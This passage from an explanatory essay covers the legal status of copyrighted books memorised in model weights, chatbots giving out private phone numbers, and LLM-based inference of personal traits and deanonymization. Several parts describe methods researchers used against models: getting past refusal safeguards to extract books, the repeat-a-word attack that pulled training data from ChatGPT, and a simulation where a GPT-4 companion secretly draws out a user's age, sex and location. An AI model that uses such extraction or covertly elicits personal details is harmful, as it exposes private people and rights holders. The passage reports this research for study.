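| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Researchers bypassed them, but the model later refused | $1.37 |

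The researchers therefore got the results from Claude and GPT-4.1 only after getting around the safeguards. The table isn't a ranking of the four companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the run that produced the most text. GPT-4.1's low score reflects its refusal to continue past the end of the first chapter as well as what it had memorised. The researchers could extract other parts of some books when they started from later chapters.

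Harry Potter was again unusual, as recall was 10 per cent or less in most of the experiments on books in copyright. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of which were in copyright (the Harry Potter novel and *1984*). None of the four models could continue the control novel, as the researchers expected, or *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan that was in the pirated collection. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

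Models often invented text when they had not memorised the original. With its safeguards bypassed, GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* but still wrote scenes using the novel's characters and parts of its plot. A reader without the book might not be able to tell copied text from invented text.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. After the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further training can also make commercial models reproduce long passages of copyrighted books that they normally withhold.

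### Do the weights contain a copy?

If a user can get a book out of a model, the book must be in the weights in some form, which may or may not legally count as a "copy". If it does, a company that shares the weights might be distributing the book with every download. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded a million times. They add that US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and that a court could order the destruction of an infringing model. They also point out that treating weights as copies would fall hardest on developers who share their weights openly, and they see no good policy reason for that.

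The Munich Regional Court has twice found that a model contained copies of copyrighted works. GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters, composers and publishers, brought both cases. In November 2025 it won against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, the court confirmed that OpenAI was storing and reproducing its members' lyrics without a licence or payment. The ruling treated both the lyrics in the model's weights and those in the chatbot's answers as possible infringing copies.

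On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and nobody disputed that Suno had trained the model on them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court found that the model had memorised the works and reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts. It held that the memorised versions in the model were themselves reproductions, and that they were not covered by the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns, trends and correlations.

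The judges ordered Suno to stop storing the six works in the model's weights and to stop offering that model in Germany. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, their 143-page judgment includes its own musicological analysis. The judges also applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and concluded that it was not protected by fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, the court held the provider, not the user, liable for the output.

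Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce a copy. They say that someone who needs hundreds or thousands of attempts to get one looks more like they are misusing the model, and should bear some of the responsibility. By this reasoning, a song that a model reproduces on request supports a stronger claim against the developer than a Harry Potter novel that it reproduces only after someone bypasses the safeguards.

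The High Court in London reached a different result on 4 November 2025. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

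The judge accepted that an "article" in the relevant law could be intangible, such as software, but held that it must contain a copy to be an infringing copy. In an extract quoted in Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), the judge reasons that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. A model made using infringing copies was therefore not itself an infringing copy, because it had never stored any. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) summarises the underlying finding of fact that training on the photographs had altered the model's weights, but the weights held learned patterns and features and never the visual information in the photographs.

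The two courts were partly answering different legal questions. The Munich court had to decide whether works stored in a model and output to users were reproductions, while the London court had to decide whether importing a model counted as dealing in an infringing copy. The Munich judges also found that the songs were in the model, whereas the London judge found that the photographs were not. Both findings could be correct, since a model can memorise one work and not another. The London judgment would help a developer much less if a claimant showed that a model could reproduce the claimant's own work.

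### Appeals and other cases

None of the three rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Suno judgment is a first-instance ruling, and the court has yet to set damages. In December 2025 a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). According to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, a preview of the hearing by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable.

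Getty argues on appeal that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a developer could be liable in Britain for a model that has memorised nothing. That would go further than the Munich rulings, which depend on what the models stored.

The first case on generative AI at the Court of Justice of the European Union may not settle the copyright status of model weights. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot that drew on the company's articles. Gemini can fetch news stories from the web while answering, so it can pass on an article that its weights don't contain. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Hungarian court asked two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

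In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that the publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, which doesn't include training. He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of those views are provisional.

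Szpunar concluded that Google could infringe publishers' rights through Gemini's answers in some circumstances. Rijo (2026) identifies two in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*: getting past a paywall to collect an article, and following the article's phrasing so closely that readers can skip the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

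American courts have so far said more about training than about outputs. In 2025, judges in two cases brought by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, held that training a language model can be fair use, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both cases the authors had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. The measurements in the table suggest that such evidence would have been hard to find for Kadrey's novel. An author whose book a model had memorised might have a better case. Coates, who is also suing Meta, wrote a book that Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorised.

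This variation is a problem for class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many. Those few generally have to show that the whole group shares legal and factual questions, but whether a model contains a book depends on the model and the book, and the answer can differ even for two books by the same author.

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling for the information company Thomson Reuters in its AI training lawsuit against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had competed with it in legal research (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect people to test its reasoning in the pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

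### Is a recited novel an information hazard?

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard requires true information whose spread may cause harm. A novel is fiction, and most song lyrics are neither true nor false. Even so, a model that recites a novel arguably conveys true information about which words the author wrote. That satisfies the definition, but the publisher has already made those words public, and reading them endangers nobody. The harm is that the copyright owner may lose a sale or a licence fee.

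Copyright also protects an author's wording rather than the facts, while the danger in hazardous information comes from the facts. If a chatbot retells a news story entirely in its own words, the reader learns the same facts, but the publisher has a much weaker complaint about copied text. Rewording the instructions for a poison leaves them just as dangerous.

Payment could also resolve the objection to reproducing lyrics, but it would not make a poison recipe safe to hand out. GEMA objected that OpenAI had used the lyrics without a licence and had paid the songwriters nothing. If OpenAI bought a licence, that complaint would be resolved even if the model still produced the same lyrics.

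Copyright law also does not always require that anyone be able to read the copy. Cooper and colleagues point out that a copy inside a model might matter legally even if there were no practical way to extract it. However, text that nobody could ever retrieve is not an information hazard, because it cannot spread.

Bostrom's entry for commercial harm is the intellectual property hazard, in which a firm gains a competitive advantage by obtaining a rival's intellectual property. The dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross fits it well, because Ross used Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing product. A chatbot that recites a bestseller fits less well, because the person who receives the text is usually a reader rather than a rival, and the publisher was willing to let readers have the book if they paid for it.

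The AI company may itself be the competitor. Suno's songs might compete with the recordings that GEMA's members are paid for, and press publishers say that chatbot summaries replace visits to their websites. The publishers' complaint is close to Bostrom's worry about easy copying. But the harm belongs in his catalogue only if the entry is read broadly, because he was mainly describing firms that learn something useful about a rival, and an AI company whose model reproduces a published song has learnt nothing that the song's owner wanted to hide.

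It is also uncertain how much copyright holders lose when a model reproduces a book. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use models to copy books, because "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". Tests on commercial models support this view. Getting most of the Harry Potter novel from Claude cost about $120, far more than a paperback. Gemini's version cost less than $3 but lacked nearly a quarter of the text by the researchers' measure. The books that models memorise best also tend to be the easiest to find elsewhere.

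Song lyrics are a more serious case because they are short. If a model reproduces each token with probability 0.99, it will reproduce a 300-token lyric in full about once in 20 tries, but a whole novel practically never. A chatbot can fit the entire lyric into one answer, and someone who wanted only the words then has no reason to visit a licensed lyrics site. The harm is lost income for songwriters, not a danger created by what the reader has learned.

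An unpublished book would pose a greater information hazard than a published one. If a stolen manuscript ended up in a model's training data and the model recited the ending a month before publication, the author would lose control of a secret, a rival could rush out a similar story, and readers would have the ending spoiled. Bostrom's catalogue covers all of these harms, and DeepMind's category includes trade secrets. Publication would remove most of the hazard but leave the author's copyright unchanged.

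A filter that compares a model's output with published books can stop the model from reciting them, which addresses the publisher's complaint because that complaint is about the wording. The filter is less useful against dangerous information, since it would block a page copied from a chemistry textbook but let through a paraphrase that kept every dangerous step.

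## Private phone numbers given out by chatbots

In 2026 people in several countries got calls from strangers because a chatbot had presented their private phone numbers as those of businesses. One of them is Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who prefers not to give his surname. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that he received at least eight such calls or messages between August and October. The first came from a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a fast version of Google's model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others wanted a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo or somewhere to have a car cleaned. When Fernando could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but a Russian man looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT, which gave it as a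 restaurant's.

Eileen Guo had described similar cases in *MIT Technology Review* in May. According to Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian translation of Guo's article, a stranger contacted the Israeli software developer Daniel Abraham in March for help with an account on the payment app PayBox. Gemini had listed Abraham's number for customer support on WhatsApp, which PayBox doesn't offer. Guo also mentioned a Reddit user who complained of a month of calls from people looking for lawyers, designers and locksmiths, but she could not verify the complaint.

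Chatbots have also given out phone numbers that belonged to the person named. In April a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private number. Yael Eiger and two collaborators at the university are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). After Guo's article appeared, a reporter for Gizmodo (2026) tried several chatbots, and ChatGPT gave out the reporter's address and phone number.

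Nobody knows how often chatbots give out private phone numbers. DeleteMe, a company that removes people's details from the web, told Guo that customer enquiries about generative AI had risen by 400 per cent in seven months, to a few thousand. About 55 per cent concerned ChatGPT, 20 per cent Gemini and 15 per cent Claude. These figures are weak evidence about the rate of disclosure, because the company sells a remedy and its customers are unusually worried about privacy. The split between chatbots may just reflect how many people use each one.

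### Memorised, found or made up

A chatbot could produce a private number in three ways. It could reproduce a number it memorised from its training text, find one on a web page while answering, or make up a plausible string of digits that happens to be someone's number. The table shows the evidence that would support each explanation.

| Possible cause | Evidence the company could look for | Evidence an outsider could look for |
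|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The number appears in the training text | The model still gives the number with web search switched off |
| Found on a web page | Logs show that the chatbot retrieved a page with the number on it | The answer links to such a page, and the number disappears with search switched off |
| Made up | The number appears in neither the training text nor the retrieved pages | Repeated requests produce different numbers, or numbers that resemble the correct one |

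Experts disagree about why chatbots gave out Fernando's number. He has had it since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the chatbots may be retrieving numbers that appear next to business names on web pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the model may have generated the number without drawing on any business record. Google also blamed a possible hallucination, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, and an ordinary Google search for the number found nothing. The search result does not rule out memorisation, since a page containing the number may have disappeared after the developers collected their training data.

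A made-up number can easily reach a real person. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, so at most 200 million are possible. Spain has roughly 60 million mobile lines, so a random number in this format has at least a 30 per cent chance of ringing somebody's phone.

It is much harder to explain by pure chance why the same person's phone rang eight times. Suppose that chatbots invent Spanish mobile numbers completely at random, and that each line receives an average of λ wrong calls over three months. The expected number of people who receive exactly eight is then:

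60,000,000 × e^(−λ) × λ⁸ ÷ 8!

For this to equal one person, λ has to be about 0.4. Customers would have had to call some 80 million made-up numbers, and about a third of people with a Spanish mobile would have received at least one such call, which somebody would have noticed.

The number must therefore have been much more likely to come up than others. Memorisation or a web page could explain this, but so could Hernández-Orallo's hypothesis, because he points out that language models do not produce all digits equally often and may favour certain sequences. The variety of businesses counts somewhat against an old listing for a single company, which would explain calls for a pharmacy or a bicycle shop but not for both. A directory page that showed the number beside many businesses would fit better. A useful test would be to ask for the numbers of many unrelated businesses with search switched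 off. If Fernando's number kept appearing, the model would probably have a general tendency to produce those digits, though that tendency might come from a number repeated often in its training text.

Abraham's number has a more obvious source. He searched for it and found that somebody had posted it on a local question-and-answer site in 2015. That makes it more likely that Gemini memorised the number or found it online, but it doesn't show which, or explain why Gemini linked the number to PayBox. When Abraham later asked Gemini how to contact PayBox, it gave him a third person's WhatsApp number. When Guo asked, it gave the number of a credit card company that works with PayBox. Gemini evidently had no stable answer to the question.

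An earlier case involving Meta's assistant in WhatsApp looks more like a partly correct guess. According to The Guardian, a man named Smethurst asked the assistant for the helpline of the train company TransPennine Express and received the number of James Gray, a property executive from Oxfordshire. Gray's number was on his company's website, but Meta pointed out that it also had the same first five digits as the train company's real customer service number. A model that had learnt those digits and guessed the rest could have produced Gray's number without having processed his website.

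When Smethurst pressed the assistant to explain, it first said it had taken the number from a database and then said it had generated the digits. Neither answer is good evidence of the number's origin, because a language model has no record of which training text a particular fact came from. When asked for a source, it produces a plausible explanation in the same way as it produced the number. Google, Meta and OpenAI could search their training text and logs for the number, but outsiders cannot. With an open-weight model, researchers could compare the probability of the real digits with that of random ones, much as they do for passages from books.

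The remedy also depends on the cause. Taking down a web page helps only if the chatbot found the number there while answering. If the model made the number up, there is no record to delete, and the developer has to train the model to respond that it doesn't have the pharmacy's number.

### A real number in a false answer

An information hazard requires true information, but the woman who wanted a refund acted on Gemini's false statement that Fernando's number belonged to a pharmacy, so her case is one of misinformation. Gemini gave her Fernando's number without revealing that it was his. The only true thing she learnt about the number was that someone would answer it, which is true of tens of millions of Spanish numbers.

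A phone number becomes sensitive when someone can connect it to a person. The University of Washington student learnt whose number Gemini had given her and could have used it to harass that colleague. The disclosure was an information hazard even though no harm followed. Strangers intruded on Fernando, but they knew almost nothing about him until he replied. He worries most about not knowing who else might receive his number.

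The distinction holds whichever way Gemini got the number. If it memorised the digits from an old advertisement, personal data did leak from the training text, but the customers learned nothing about Fernando because the number came without its owner's name. If a pharmacy used the number before 2021, the answer was out of date rather than invented, but it still misled the customer in 2026.

The false answer did create an information hazard for the customers. One woman, believing she was writing to a clinic, sent Fernando a long message about a laser treatment for gynaecological symptoms of the menopause. WhatsApp also showed him her name and photograph. The chatbot's mistake had led her to disclose presumably true information to a stranger. Fernando blocked her at once, but someone else might have tried to blackmail her. Abraham similarly wondered what would have happened if the man who wrote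 to him had reached a dishonest person who demanded money to "solve" the problem with the account.

Some people try to cause such mistakes. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, reports that Petrini mentions cases in which Google's AI summaries showed false customer service numbers that fraudsters had planted on the web. A customer who calls one of these numbers expecting to reach a bank may read out an account number. The fraudster has then misused the chatbot to spread misinformation and used that misinformation to obtain true and valuable facts.

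### Lee Luda

Chatbots disclosed private details before ChatGPT existed. In December 2020, ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, the South Korean chatbot that the DeepMind researchers cited as an example, with the personality of a 20-year-old student. The company built it using KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to one of its other apps, Science of Love, to have their relationships analysed. According to *South Korea*, a summary of the later court case by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the conversations came from around 600,000 users and ran to roughly 9.4 billion lines.

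Lee Luda worked differently from Gemini. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the chatbot picked its replies from a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. When it gave out a name or an address, it could therefore have been repeating a stored message word for word, without memorising anything in its weights. This made the disclosures worse, since any reply might be something a real woman had once written to her boyfriend. It also meant ScatterLab could have removed a message by deleting it from the database, which developers can't do with a modern chatbot's weights.

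ScatterLab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, within weeks of its launch. In April the Commission imposed fines and penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, for eight violations. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes this as the first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminately processing personal information.

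Four years later, on 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the users' lawsuit that ScatterLab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that training a chatbot was scientific research, which required no consent. It awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per person (about $73 to $290). ScatterLab appealed, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025).

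The awards were small for each person, but if all 600,000 people whose data the company used could claim 100,000 won each, they would receive 60 billion won in total, almost 600 times the regulator's penalty.

### Personal details in GPT-2 and ChatGPT

When Lee Luda appeared, it was still uncertain whether a model could disclose personal details from its weights alone. Many researchers expected memorisation mainly in models trained many times on the same small body of text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021).

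"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes how researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text and then looked for those it had probably memorised. One clue was text that GPT-2 could predict very well but a smaller model, or an ordinary file-compression program, could not. All of them can predict a string of repeated words, but only a model trained on a stranger's address should be able to predict it. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them online and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. They confirmed that 604, about a third, were memorised.

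Most of the 604 were harmless, such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 contained the names of people outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. In one case GPT-2 reproduced a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address. Another sample included the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

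GPT-2 also attached real names to false claims. It wrote a news story about a real 2013 murder and attributed the killing to a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. As in Fernando's case, a false statement contained a real detail, but the harm is greater here because the detail identifies someone.

Developers later trained chatbots to decline requests for private details, which made leaks harder to find. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got around that training by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The chatbot eventually switched to other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200. They found memorised personal details, including email addresses and phone numbers, in 16.9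 per cent of the outputs they checked.

These attacks recovered whatever the model produced. Getting a particular person's number is harder, because the model may not have memorised it and may invent one instead. The reports from 2026 suggest that web search has made this easier, since a chatbot can look up a number it hasn't memorised, without the user needing to know any tricks.

### Why a published number can still be private

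Gray's number was on his company's website, and Abraham's had been online for more than a decade. Anyone could already find both numbers, so if privacy means secrecy, a chatbot reveals nothing private by giving them out.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and passing it on violates their privacy if it breaks those norms. Later versions of the theory describe a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an infection in confidence, to get treatment. The doctor can tell a specialist without breaking the norms, but giving the same information to the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy because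 the recipient and the terms have changed.

Gray published his number for people interested in property, not for train passengers with complaints. Likewise, somebody who uploaded a conversation to Science of Love wanted relationship advice and had no reason to expect a chatbot to repeat the messages to strangers. The other person in the conversation had even more reason to object, because they had uploaded nothing.

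The theory also explains how giving out public details can cause harm. A phone number on an obscure page from 2015 has some protection because few people will ever find it, and a chatbot removes that protection when it gives the number in answer to a question. Some of DeleteMe's customers have reported answers that also included the person's address, employer and relatives. A stalker can get all of this with one question instead of an afternoon of searching.

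One objection is that norms change, and the theory seems to favour whatever people are used to. Phone companies once delivered printed directories with the names, addresses and numbers of most households, and few people thought this a violation. Gizmodo observes that in 2026 people treat the same details as among the most intimate facts about a person. Nissenbaum treats existing norms as a starting point, but accepts a new flow of information if it serves the people involved and the purposes of the setting better than the old one. This makes the theory more flexible but less decisive, since two people can agree on every detail of a flow and still disagree about whether it is an improvement. The case of a chatbot giving strangers someone's unlisted mobile number as a pharmacy's is easy to judge, because the flow helps nobody.

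Language models have not applied these norms reliably. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Niloofar Mireshghallah, Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested them with situations such as one person confiding in another. GPT-4 revealed private information 39 per cent of the time in situations where people would not have, and ChatGPT did so 57 per cent of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the task is no simpler. To judge whether to give out a phone number, a chatbot has to know why the number's owner published it and who is asking, but web pages rarely give the reason and users rarely say who they are.

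### Correcting or erasing a fact held in weights

Petrini says that Fernando can ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is public. It requires companies to keep this data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, to have data erased.

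These rights are hard to apply to a model's weights, which have no entry for Fernando that an employee could change. Each weight contributes to a huge number of answers, so changing one to suppress his number could alter other answers. Removing the number from the training text and training the model again would work, but developers don't retrain a large model for every request.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they do not, because the model stores mathematical relationships between pieces of words rather than information about particular people. On that view, a person can demand corrections to a chatbot's output but not to the model itself.

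The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter position in a December 2024 opinion, saying that developers cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must decide this case by case. They can impose fines or restrictions on a developer that trained a model unlawfully, and in some cases order it to erase the model.

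The Board did not say how low a probability must be to count as insignificant. This matters for a product with many users. If a chatbot gives out someone's number once in a million answers, it will do so about a thousand times in a billion answers.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints that test these rules. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told the complainant that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to certain prompts only by blocking all information about that person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an ordinary citizen. ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted of murdering two of his sons, while correctly giving his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped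 repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

Filtering the output is the most practical way to stop a chatbot from giving out a private phone number, because a program can recognise the sequence of digits even if the spacing changes. However, the company has to keep a list of the numbers it is supposed to remove, and if a phone company later gives Fernando's number to a real pharmacy, the chatbot will withhold the correct answer. People also have to discover the problem before they can ask for help, and Fernando discovered it only because a customer sent him a screenshot.

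Courts can judge a chatbot's answer without deciding what the model's weights contain. *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* (Fabbretti, 2026) describes the case of a neuroradiologist who had run a department at a hospital in Aachen. Google's AI Mode, which generates answers to searches, generated the false claim that he had sexually harassed his secretary and received a suspended prison sentence. Another person had committed the crime. A German court treated the answer as Google's own statement and held the company responsible, the second such ruling in Germany. The doctor did not have to prove whether Google's model had memorised the story, found it or made it up.

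## Personal facts inferred from harmless text

Besides repeating private details it has memorised or looked up, such as a phone number, a chatbot can disclose facts that nobody has written down. It could work out where an anonymous author lives, for example, if the author's harmless remarks contain enough clues. DeepMind's researchers called this risk "correctly inferring private information".

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't mention a place, but OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where this traffic manoeuvre is particularly common. The comment linked its author to hook turns and the model's training had linked hook turns to Melbourne, but no source stated that this person lived there. The researchers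 invented the comment to protect real people, but modelled it closely on ones they had collected.

### How a few traits single someone out

Thousands of people may share any one trait, but far fewer share several. Suppose that an anonymous author lives in a city of one million people, and that a model infers the author's sex (shared by 1 in 2 residents), ten-year age band (1 in 10), occupation (1 in 200) and district (1 in 50). If these traits are independent, the number of residents who fit is:

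1,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 5

One more detail, such as a recent knee operation, might leave a single person.

Traits are often correlated. Suppose the author is a nurse and the city has 5,000 nurses, or 1 in 200 residents. If occupation and sex were independent, half of the nurses would be women. If nine in ten are women instead, the same calculation leaves nine people when the author is a woman and only one when the author is a man. Correlation therefore makes people with a common combination of traits harder to identify and people with a rare one easier to identify. Most nurses in this city have the common combination, so the average nurse is in a group of 8.2 people, compared with five under independence.

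District can matter in the same way. If a fifth of the nurses live near the main hospital, a female nurse there shares her description with about 90 people instead of nine. To allow for all such links, each fraction has to be the share among people who already fit the earlier traits:

people left = population × P(sex) × P(age | sex) × P(occupation | sex, age) × P(district | sex, age, occupation)

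The vertical bar means "given".

An exact date of birth narrows the search much more than an age band. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population. The figure is so high because eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. In a postal area of 8,000 people, with birthdays spread evenly, a given resident also has about an 87 per cent chance of being the only person with their combination. The two percentages match partly by luck, because postal areas vary greatly in size.

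Personal facts inferred from an author's posts don't reveal the author's name unless someone can compare them with a list of named people. Staab and colleagues point out that US voter records could serve as that list. Whoever made the match could then link the name to anything else in the posts, such as signs of a mental illness.

### What models could guess in 2023

Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The models had to guess up to eight traits for each author: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The researchers first spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording the answers. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for harder cases, while the models received only the comments.

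GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2 per cent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8 per cent) and least accurate on income (62.5 per cent). The researchers estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human investigators and took 1/240 of the time.

These figures measure how often the model's guesses matched the researchers' guesses. Nobody asked the commenters whether the guesses were right, so if a comment misled both the researchers and the model in the same way, the model's guess counted as correct. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored only traits they were at least "quite certain" about. The test therefore doesn't show how much a model could learn from a typical profile.

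A full description is also harder to get right than a single trait. GPT-4 was right about age 78.3 per cent of the time, occupation 71.6 per cent and location 86.2 per cent. If its errors were independent, it would get those three and sex all correct only about 47 per cent of the time, so more than half of its descriptions in the city example would point to the wrong group. A location in the study could also be a whole city rather than a district.

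A chatbot could also ask for the clues. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4 posed as a friendly companion while secretly trying to learn a user's age, sex and place of residence. Another copy played the user and was told not to reveal these traits. Over 224 conversations, the questioner guessed 59.2 per cent of them correctly. No real people took part, so the result is weak evidence of how much people would reveal.

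Newer models have replaced all nine in the study. Among those nine, larger models generally did better, with accuracy rising from 51 per cent for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66 per cent for the largest.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

It is hard to check a guess about who runs an anonymous account without exposing the owner. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, mostly avoided this problem by hiding identities that people had already made public. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the user.

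The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the others. The study reports such results using two measures:

precision = correct identifications ÷ all identifications made

recall = correct identifications ÷ all people who could have been identified

The agent's precision was 90 per cent (226 of 251) and its recall was 67 per cent (226 of 338). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

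The researchers also tried the agent on people who had not made their identities public. Anthropic had released partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that the agent identified nine of those 33 correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify this.

In a larger test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One program found the accounts most similar to each profile, and language models then chose the best match or none. For comparison, the researchers adapted a well-known method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public profiles on the film site IMDb. Accepting only the more confident matches raised each method's precision but lowered its recall.

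| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search using a language model | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search followed by language-model reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours the newer methods, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed theirs for tables of ratings, not career histories. In a fairer test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match what each of 9,781 Reddit users had written in a large film forum with what the same person had written in smaller ones. Both methods used the same extracted films and estimated ratings. At 99 per cent precision, the older method identified nobody and the newer one identified 2.8 per cent of the users.

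Enough opinions about films can identify someone, even if no single opinion is sensitive. At 90 per cent precision, the newer method identified 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The researchers accept that their tests may overstate recall. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn probably take less care to hide than people who want to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Some models may also have memorised the posts during training, but more reasoning raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent at 99 per cent precision, which suggests that memorisation doesn't fully explain the results. On the other hand, the tests used models such as GPT-5.2, and newer ones are more capable.

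In all of these larger tests, the person was certain to be somewhere among the candidates. An investigator usually doesn't know that, and the uncertainty can greatly reduce precision. Let π be the share of people who have a matching account, *t* the share of them whom the method matches correctly, *m* the share whom it matches wrongly, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it matches with somebody:

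precision = π*t* ÷ (π*t* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*)

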